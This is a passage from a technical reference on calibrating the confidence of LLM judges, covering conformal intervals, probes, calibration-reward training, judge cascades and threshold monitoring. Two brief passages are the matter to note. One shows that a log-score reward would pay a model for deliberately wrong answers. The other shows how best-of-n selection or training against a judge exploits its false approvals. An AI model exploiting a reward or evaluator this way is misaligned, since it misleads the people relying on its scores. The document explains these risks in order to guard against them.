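3. For a new case, report the interval from $\hat{y}-\hat{q}$ to $\hat{y}+\hat{q}$.

With 19 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, $\hat{q}$ is the 18th smallest gap. If that gap is 0.8 and the judge rates a new summary 3.6, the interval runs from 2.8 to 4.4. If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the interval contains the human rating with at least 90% probability, averaged over calibration sets. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of accepted verdicts, which is also called coverage.

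These intervals all have the same width, so they do not show which ratings are doubtful. Sheng and colleagues therefore compared methods that vary the width. A second, small model takes the judge's logits for the ratings 1 to 5 and learns from labelled cases which human ratings are plausible. In R2CCP, the method they prefer, this model is a neural network that estimates a probability distribution over the human rating. The interval spans the ratings whose estimated density exceeds a calibrated cutoff.

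Human ratings can take only certain values, so the researchers then round the ends of the interval to these values. On a scale of whole numbers, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3. Rounding makes it 2 to 4, so it also includes the ratings 2 and 4, which it had narrowly missed.

They tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all much weaker than current models. The next table shows R2CCP's results for GPT-4o mini on SummEval, where the human rating is the average of three experts on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column shows the width of a simple interval around one expert's rating. The comparison slightly favours the expert, because the average includes her own rating.

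| Quality | Width, judge | Hit rate, judge | Width, one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.68 | 92.2% | 0.67 |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 92.8% | 2.00 |
| Fluency | 0.91 | 91.0% | 1.33 |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 93.4% | 2.00 |

The intervals for consistency and fluency are narrow enough to be useful. For coherence, the average interval spans about two-thirds of the scale, so a single rating from the judge gives little information. But one expert's rating would leave almost as much uncertainty, so replacing the judge with a person would help less than it seems.

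The midpoint of the interval can also serve as a corrected rating. For GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings, this reduced the average error from 1.98 points to 0.49. The rank correlation with the experts rose only slightly, from 0.319 for the probability-weighted rating to 0.336. The labels therefore mostly corrected the scale, much as recalibration does for a confidence score.

Hit rates were lower on four reasoning datasets of about 200 cases each. With GPT-4o mini on CosmosQA, one method averaged 73% before rounding, against a target of 90%. Sheng and colleagues suspect the small samples, but these should only make the intervals wider or less stable, because the guarantee holds on average for any sample size. The shortfall suggests that one of the guarantee's assumptions failed, which could happen if the same cases were used both to train the small model and to calibrate its intervals.

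The hit rate fell further when the researchers calibrated R2CCP on news summaries and applied it to dialogue summaries. For consistency, it was about 31% for all three judges, even after rounding.

A developer who also wants to abstain can use the interval's width as a score and accept only ratings with narrow intervals. The 90% then no longer applies to the ratings she accepts. For example, if half of the intervals are narrow and contain the human rating 84% of the time, and the wide ones contain it 96% of the time, the overall rate is 90% but the rate for accepted ratings is only 84%. To control the error rate among accepted ratings, she should define an error, such as a human rating outside the interval, and use the exact bound to set a threshold on the width, with labelled cases that were not used to build the intervals.

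## Getting a better score from one call

Averaging over both answer orders, or over several prompts, improves a confidence score but requires extra calls. A developer who runs an open-weight judge can instead use one call per case and either train a small model to read the judge's activations or train the judge itself to state better confidence scores. Both methods need far more labels than setting a threshold. The models that researchers probed or trained have at most 109 billion parameters, and all are weaker than the best judges of late 2026.

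### The Brier score

Most of these methods train on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the verdict is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the verdict is right with probability $p$, the expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

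The last term does not depend on $q$, so the penalty is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a measure that rewards truthful probabilities this way a proper scoring rule.

However, a good Brier score does not guarantee a good ranking. The ten invented verdicts from the start have a Brier score of 0.213. Giving all ten a confidence of 0.70 would improve it to 0.210, but the AUROC would drop from 0.74 to 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so a model can improve its Brier score just by lowering inflated confidence scores.

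### A linear probe on the judge's activations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer:

$$c(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

$h(x)$ is the list of activations at the last token, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights and constant. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, $h(x)$ contains 8,192 numbers. The judge stays unchanged, and the probe adds almost no computation.

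The researchers fitted each probe by minimising the Brier score on 4,000 labelled answer pairs from the PPE benchmark. Half of the pairs were labelled by human preference, and the other half had answers that could be checked, for example in maths or code. The probes worked best on middle layers, so the researchers used layer 16 for the judges with 8 and 32 billion parameters and layer 32 for those with 70 billion. All the judges reasoned before giving a verdict and were prompted to express any uncertainty in their reasoning. The probe could then detect that uncertainty.

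The table gives ECE for two of the judges. "Vote of ten" is the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority.

| Judge | Dataset | Stated confidence | Vote of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
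| Qwen 32B | PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE Preference | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe is much better calibrated than stated confidence on the first three datasets but worse on RewardBench, which is easy for these judges. Qwen 32B was right on 79.7% of JudgeBench pairs and 93.8% of RewardBench pairs. If it was overconfident throughout JudgeBench, its stated confidence averaged about 0.90 there. On RewardBench, the ECE of 0.027 for stated confidence puts the average between 0.91 and 0.97. The judge states a confidence of a little over 0.9 almost regardless of the material, which is close to its actual accuracy on RewardBench.

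The probe's scores, by contrast, are too low on easier material, because it was trained on PPE, where the judges make many more errors. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that this caution is desirable in medicine, law or finance. The low scores matter little for abstention, because the developer can set a lower threshold.

### Does the probe rank verdicts better?

In an appendix comparing accuracy at different confidence thresholds, the probe's most confident verdicts were more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. This does not show which score is better, because fewer verdicts will pass a threshold of 0.9 if the score rarely exceeds it, and a smaller accepted set is often more accurate. A fair comparison would measure accuracy with the same share of verdicts accepted under each score.

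The same appendix gives AUROCs on JudgeBench, which are more informative. J1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen that Meta fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | Token probability | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.515 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
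| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.435 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

The probe cut Llama 70B's ECE on JudgeBench by almost half but did not change its AUROC. Across the seven judges, the probe's average lead over stated confidence was 0.012. The test used only 620 JudgeBench pairs, so the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.58 is about ±0.05, and most of these differences could be noise.

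Small gains can still be useful when the judge is reasonably accurate. Under the normal model from the discussion of thresholds, Qwen 32B would cover about 45% of JudgeBench at a 10% error target with the probe and 38% with stated confidence. With Llama 70B, which is right only 64% of the time, neither score would give useful coverage.

Token probability did no better than stated confidence for any of these judges, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning before the verdict makes the probability less informative. Stated confidence did much better with Qwen 32B than with the older Qwen models that Badshah and colleagues tested, where it was no better than chance. The prompt here asked how likely the verdict was to be correct, which was clearer than what their prompt asked.

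A developer with an open-weight judge should therefore measure the AUROC of stated confidence before collecting thousands of labels for a probe. If she trains one, she should set the threshold on its raw output, because clipping it to the range 0 to 1, as the researchers did, can create ties among the most confident verdicts.

### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the reward. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for an incorrect one, the reward is

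$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.81. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model always does best with the answer most likely to be right. An answer the model knows to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, incurs no Brier penalty, but its reward is also 0.

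This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the reward instead added the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome, an answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or −0.19, on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0, would earn 0, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1, the reward for a correct answer.

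Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs to give the model good reason to be unsure. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the average over six other datasets. The "separate classifier" is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether answers were correct.

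| Score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% on HotpotQA with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training. The ordinary model's token probability ranked answers there slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, though its ECE was twelve times as high. Someone who picks a threshold using labelled examples would have gained nothing from RLCR on HotpotQA. RLCR did better on the unfamiliar datasets and in maths, where a second model trained with RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for token probability.

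The linear probe's scores are also calibrated but do little to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. The probe used the final layer, though, and Radharapu and colleagues found that middle layers work better.

Part of RLCR's improvement comes from having the model write an analysis of possible mistakes after it answers and before it gives its confidence. Without this analysis, the average reply fell from 249 tokens to 113, but ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

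### ConfTuner

Reinforcement learning needs many sampled answers per question. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train on the confidence number alone. The model answers a question once, and the researchers then read the probability $q_i$ that it assigns to each number $i$ from 0 to 100. The loss is the expected Brier score over all of these numbers:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

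If the model puts 70% on "90" and 30% on "60" and its answer is wrong, the loss is $0.7 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.36$, or about 0.68. Training then lowers the loss by moving probability towards smaller numbers. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If the tokenizer splits numbers like "90" into digits, a developer can use a scale of 0 to 9 instead.

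Two thousand HotpotQA questions were enough for training, which took four minutes on four graphics cards. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.592 | 0.674 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.616 | 0.686 | 0.378 | 0.287 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.439 | 0.188 |

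Unlike the probe, ConfTuner clearly improved discrimination, but the gains varied. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, Ministral's AUROC was still only 0.515 after training.

The most relevant experiment for judging used a trained Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, against 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Three-quarters of that lead came from StrategyQA, and on the other four datasets the two were within 0.02 of each other. Still, the result suggests that developers whose judge is a closed model could train a small open model to rate the judge's verdicts, which would add one cheap call. They would have to test this on verdicts first, because the experiment covered answers to questions.

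### Why trained confidence stays near the top

In their September 2026 study, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for their finding that ECE fell during RLCR training while AUROC did not rise. Before training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B all stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. If a model writes "0.30" once in a thousand answers, a batch of 32 answers to the same question has only about a 3% chance of containing it.

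The mathematics of the update adds to the problem. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The gradient for that value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i (u_i - J).$$

A value with a probability near zero gets an update near zero, however high its reward would be. ConfTuner's loss doesn't require sampling each value, but its gradient has the same form, so rare values still get small updates.

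Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 0.70 and its wrong ones 0.20. The researchers select equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that low confidence is no longer rare. They train the model to reproduce the reasoning from correct answers but not wrong ones.

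The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight others.

| Training | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

On the test benchmarks, RLCR raised AUROC above the untrained model's by 0.105 in maths and 0.037 elsewhere, even though its AUROC may have stayed flat on the training curve. The confidence prior therefore seems to limit RLCR without making it useless. CalibSFT raised AUROC further with all five reinforcement-learning methods in the study, by 0.04 to 0.11 in maths and 0.01 to 0.05 elsewhere.

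Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE outside maths but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

### A judge trained with the Brier score

RLCR, ConfTuner and CalibSFT were built for models that answer questions, and were tested mainly on maths and question answering. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to pairwise judges, training Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability $p$ that answer B is better. The reward was $1 - (p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the label favours B and 0 if it favours A. Because $p$ also determines the verdict, the judge cannot raise its reward by picking the wrong answer with low confidence.

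The labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the researchers prompted with a random persona each time to imitate a varied population. They trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each and tested on 1,000 pairs with ten labels each. "Agreement" is the share of verdicts that match Gemini's majority label.

| Judge and score | Agreement | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stated | 77.7% | 0.118 | 0.162 |
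| Gemma, token probability with temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Gemma, trained | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Qwen, stated | 67.2% | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Qwen, token probability with temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen, trained | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Training mainly improves the verdicts. The trained Gemma judge was no better calibrated than one with temperature scaling, which learns only a single number. The main results do not include AUROC, but the Brier scores allow a rough estimate. A judge that is right 87.1% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.871 would have a Brier score of about 0.112, and the trained Gemma judge had 0.095. The same baseline for the temperature-scaled judge is 0.156, and that judge had 0.122. Both judges' confidence scores seem to carry some information about which verdicts are right, and training did not obviously add to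 it. This estimate assumes that the researchers computed the Brier scores against the majority label.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to answer order. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders in 90.1% of cases, up from 49.6% when it stated its confidence without training. Gemma's rate rose from 73.0% to 89.3%. This consistency reduces the need for a second call with the answers swapped.

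All these figures measure agreement with Gemini. On PandaLM, a benchmark with three human labels per case, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That test covered only the verdicts, so it is still unknown whether the stated probabilities match human disagreement.

### What each method needs

The table lists what each method in this reference requires. The label counts are the ones used in the studies, and fewer may be enough. They exclude the separate calibration set needed to set the threshold. "Text" means the developer needs only the judge's written reply.

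| Method | Access | Labels for training or prompts | Extra calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the verdict | Logprobs | None | 0 |
| Stated confidence | Text | None | 0 |
| Digit-weighted stated confidence | Logprobs | None | 0 |
| Example judgments in one prompt | Logprobs | About 5 | 0 |
| VERDI's reasoning signals | Text | About 500 | 0 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 4,000 | 0 |
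| ConfTuner | Weights | 2,000 | 0 |
| RLCR | Weights | 15,000 to 20,000 | 0 |
| CalibSFT before RLCR | Weights | RLCR's questions, with 50 sampled answers each | 0 |
| Judge trained with a Brier reward | Weights | 50,000 | 0 |
| Same verdict in both answer orders | Text | None | 1 |
| Average over both answer orders | Logprobs | None | 1 |
| Vote of three differently worded prompts | Logprobs | None | 2 |
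| Five simulated annotators | Logprobs | About 25 | 4 |
| Vote of ten samples | Text | None | 9 |
| Learned combination of example subsets | Logprobs | About 3,000 | 154 |

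## Escalating uncertain cases and keeping the threshold valid

When a judge abstains, the developer must decide what to do with the case. She can leave it undecided, but then the accepted verdicts no longer represent all cases, and a leaderboard built from them alone would miss many of the closest comparisons. More often she will pass the case to a person or a stronger judge, and that choice changes the requirements for the confidence score.

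If uncertain cases go to human reviewers, the accepted verdicts should contain few errors, and there should be no more abstentions than the reviewers have time to check. If they go to a stronger judge, the goal is accuracy over all cases. Accepting a wrong verdict then does harm only if the stronger judge would have got the case right. If both judges would get it wrong, escalating it costs money without fixing the error. The confidence score should therefore identify the cases that the stronger judge would correct.

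### What a weak ranking costs

Suppose a cheap judge costs $1 per 1,000 verdicts and is right 80% of the time, and a strong judge costs $10 and is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the strong judge corrects 120 of the cheap judge's 200 errors but gets 20 of the other 800 cases wrong. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two prices and $e$ is the share of cases escalated, the cascade costs

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

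Escalating 300 cases costs $4. The cascade is cheaper than the strong judge alone as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of cases.

Its accuracy depends on which 300 cases it escalates. A random choice would include 60 errors and 240 correct verdicts. The strong judge would correct 36 of the 60 errors but get 6 of the 240 wrong, raising the number of correct verdicts from 800 to 830. The table shows the same calculation for better scores, using the normal model from the discussion of thresholds.

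| AUROC | Errors among the 300 escalated | Accepted-set error | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 20.0% | 83.0% |
| 0.6 | 81 | 17.0% | 84.3% |
| 0.85 | 145 | 7.9% | 88.3% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 0% | 91.8% |

With an AUROC of 0.6, 219 of the cascade's 300 escalations are verdicts that were already right, and the cascade misses 119 errors. To reach 88.3%, it would have to escalate 72% of cases, which would cost $8.20. With a perfect confidence score, the cascade would do better than the strong judge alone, because it would keep the cheap judge's right verdicts on most of the 20 cases that only the strong judge gets wrong.

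The table assumes that the strong judge corrects 60% of errors at every confidence level. In practice, low-confidence cases tend to be hard for both judges, so the gain is usually smaller.

### A cheap judge that writes nothing

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues tested a cascade that starts with JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI. JEV returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, averaged over both answer orders when JEV compares a pair of answers. TypeSafe has not published how JEV works, so its probabilities may not come from an ordinary language model's logits.

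In a comparison with fourteen language models and two reward models, JEV was right on 88.3% of 4,850 cases from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, 1.7 percentage points less than GPT-6 Astra. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra.

Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's advantage was in cases where JEV was unsure. On the 3,744 cases with a JEV confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%. On the other 1,106, GPT-6 Astra was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%.

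The language models had to state a probability for every label, so the study also shows how well a current model's stated confidence ranks its verdicts. The table gives the AUROC for single calls.

| Dataset | JEV's probability | GPT-6 Astra's stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.875 | 0.894 |
| JudgeBench | 0.745 | 0.907 |
| HaluEval | 0.827 | 0.831 |

GPT-6 Astra's figures are far better than those of older judges, such as the 0.69 estimated for GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench. Other current models gained more from a second call with the answers swapped. Averaging the scores from both orders raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.776 to 0.875 for Qwen3.8-27B, but left JEV's almost unchanged.

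### The cascade's results

Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs, then kept it fixed while testing the cascade on 1,610 other pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. Later they ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 chosen on 100 labelled pairs from each. Costs are relative to the cost of sending every pair to GPT-6 Astra.

| Pairs | JEV | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra | Escalated | Cost |
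|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade kept at least 99% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on each set, but the savings depended on how good JEV was at the task. An earlier version of the paper reported 99.4% of the accuracy at 57% of the cost, on a sample in which more than half of the pairs came from JudgeBench.

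Choosing which cases to escalate by confidence worked better than choosing them at random. On the 4,850 public cases, the cascade with a threshold of 0.9 was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost.

Replacing JEV with other cheap judges produced both kinds of failure from the invented example. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, the cascade escalated 92% of JudgeBench pairs and saved almost nothing. With GPT-OSS-120B first, it escalated only 37% and lost 7.4 points of accuracy. Both models were also less accurate than JEV, so their confidence scores are not the only cause of these failures.

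JEV is no longer the only option. The researchers tested 21 open models of the same type, and six were about as accurate. Among the models with 26 to 31 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. The lowest was for an ordinary Qwen3.8-27B model, which the researchers had not tuned for such decisions and whose label probabilities they read directly.

### A threshold for a cascade

The exact bound limits errors among accepted verdicts. Li and colleagues instead limit how much accuracy the cascade loses compared with the stronger judge. For each labelled case, $d_i$ is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. They choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

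$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. The subtracted term allows for sampling error. In simulations without it, the cascade lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of runs. With it, about 100 labels reduced that to about 5%, and separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced it to 0.6%.

This rule is an approximation and can be too lenient. If the cascade and the stronger judge do equally well on all 100 labelled pairs, $s_d$ is zero and the threshold passes. But a cascade with a true loss rate of 3% would show no loss in 100 pairs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 2% loss rate at the same confidence level takes 149 pairs with no loss.

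### Where JEV's confidence fails

JEV falls behind when it has to work out or check a result that it cannot read off the text. It trailed GPT-6 Astra by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. The cascade could compensate by escalating these cases, because JEV was usually unsure about them. On JudgeBench, the escalated pairs contained 90% of JEV's errors.

Elaborate wrong answers are a more serious problem because JEV's confidence often stays high. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers but not their content. At a threshold of 0.9, 1.5% of accepted judgments were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate.

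No threshold helped when JEV checked 200 pieces of general prose for false claims without a source text. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.498. Escalating to GPT-5.4 would not have helped much either, since it was right only 56% of the time.

A cascade also can't fix errors that both judges make. GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues also cite a less favourable study by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors on rubric criteria. In that study, a cascade saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

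### Searching before abstaining

A second attempt can also use the same model with more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. Its uncertainty score $U$ is the entropy of its probabilities for "True" and "False", read in one pass. The method has two thresholds:

1. If $U_1 \le t_1$, the first verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the judge receives the top three web search results and judges again. If $U_2 \le t_2$, the new verdict stands.
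3. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

The researchers tested four small open judges (three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B) on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, with a 20% error target. Another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with reference answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Coverage, no search | Coverage, two thresholds | Accepted-set error |
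|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 16% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 18% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 18% |

Most of this gain comes from better verdicts. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the judge with search results met the 20% target without a threshold. At a 10% target, where the score matters more, coverage was 63% on TriviaQA and 87% on PopQA but only 2% on Natural Questions and 4% on HotpotQA.

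The paper attributes the gain in coverage to the retrieved evidence, but a large part of it may come from the change of prompt. In one control test, the researchers used the search prompt without any search results, and coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% target still rose from 5% to 57%. A developer should try a reworded second prompt before paying for searches.

Averaged over 100 random splits, the error rates stayed at or below the target in every setting. However, the method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the one with the most coverage, which weakens the guarantee. With a Bonferroni correction, coverage at the 10% target fell from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. Fixed-sequence testing on a short list of pairs, ordered in advance, would probably reduce coverage less.

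### When old labels stop applying

All the threshold guarantees assume that labelled and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that nothing except the date distinguishes a labelled case from a later one. A threshold can remain valid when the cases change somewhat, as long as the error rate among accepted verdicts doesn't rise.

In 2024, Jung and colleagues tested whether thresholds remain valid when there are new models to judge. They divided their Chatbot Arena sample so that no model appeared in both halves, then set thresholds on one half and tested them on the other, in 1,000 random splits. At targets from 75% to 90% agreement with people, the cascade met the target in 90.7% to 92.5% of runs, as guaranteed. At the 85% target, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test.

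This is encouraging, but a random split puts models from the same period in both halves. Newer models may write longer and more convincing wrong answers, the change that misled JEV. The cascade also used simulated annotators, so a single-pass score might have held up less well. A threshold can fail much more badly when the dataset changes, as one did when Badshah and colleagues moved it from RewardBench to Chatbot Arena.

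Stated confidence and JEV's verdicts both depend on how the prompt is worded. JEV changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests, but it changed 4 of 48 when Li and colleagues paraphrased the instructions. Asking for a yes/no answer instead of a choice between two labels moved its probabilities by 0.055 on average.

**An updated judge or data source.** A new model version may spread its probabilities differently, even if its accuracy stays the same. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* therefore calls for recalibrating after any change of task, judge or model being judged. The web search results it used changed over three months, but the old thresholds still kept the average error below the target. On TriviaQA, with a 10% target, the error rate rose from 8% to 9%.

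Optimising outputs against the judge can raise the error rate among approved answers, even if the judge and the threshold stay the same. Suppose a model always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and always gets the other 300 wrong. The judge confidently approves 80% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones. With one answer per question, it approves 560 right answers and 9 wrong ones, an error rate of 1.6%. Now suppose the developer generates up to 20 answers per question and keeps the first that the judge approves. If the judge's errors are independent across attempts, the developer ends up with almost 700 right answers and about 137 wrong ones, an error rate of 16%.

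Training a model on the judge's verdicts has the same effect, because it rewards outputs that the judge wrongly approves. The developer has to label outputs produced after the selection or training, since earlier labels do not show these errors.

### A routine for rechecking

A developer should set a new threshold after any deliberate change to the judge, the prompt, the label names or the output format. Between such changes, she can check the old one regularly:

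1. Choose the sample size in advance, and draw that many accepted cases at random from those since the last check.
2. Have people label them without seeing the judge's verdict or score.
3. Count the errors and recompute the exact bound.

Sampling only accepted cases makes every label useful, because the target applies only to those cases. The table shows how to interpret the count for a 10% target at 90% confidence.

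| Accepted cases labelled | Keep the threshold | Unclear | Threshold has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 5 errors | 6 to 14 | 15 or more |
| 200 | 0 to 14 errors | 15 to 26 | 27 or more |

If the true error rate is 5%, the threshold passes about 62% of the time with 100 labels and 92% with 200. After an unclear result, she should draw a new, larger sample. Adding a few labels at a time until the check passes would make a bad threshold too likely to pass by chance.

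Labels on accepted verdicts can support a stricter threshold but not a more lenient one, because they include no cases below the current threshold. It also helps to label a few abstentions. If the judge is right as often on those as on the accepted cases, the score no longer separates more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones. In a cascade, each judge's accepted verdicts need a separate check, because a good judge's results can hide a bad one's when they are pooled.

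Several signs of failure appear without new human labels:

- Coverage or the average score moves sharply.
- The judge gives different verdicts on a fixed set of old cases.
- It chooses "yes" or the first answer more often than before.
- More of its verdicts change when the answers swap places.
- More replies lack a readable verdict or score.
- A stronger judge disagrees more often with a random sample of accepted verdicts.

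Any of these is a reason to run the next check sooner, but their absence does not show that the threshold still works. For example, JEV's high confidence on general prose would have looked normal on a dashboard.
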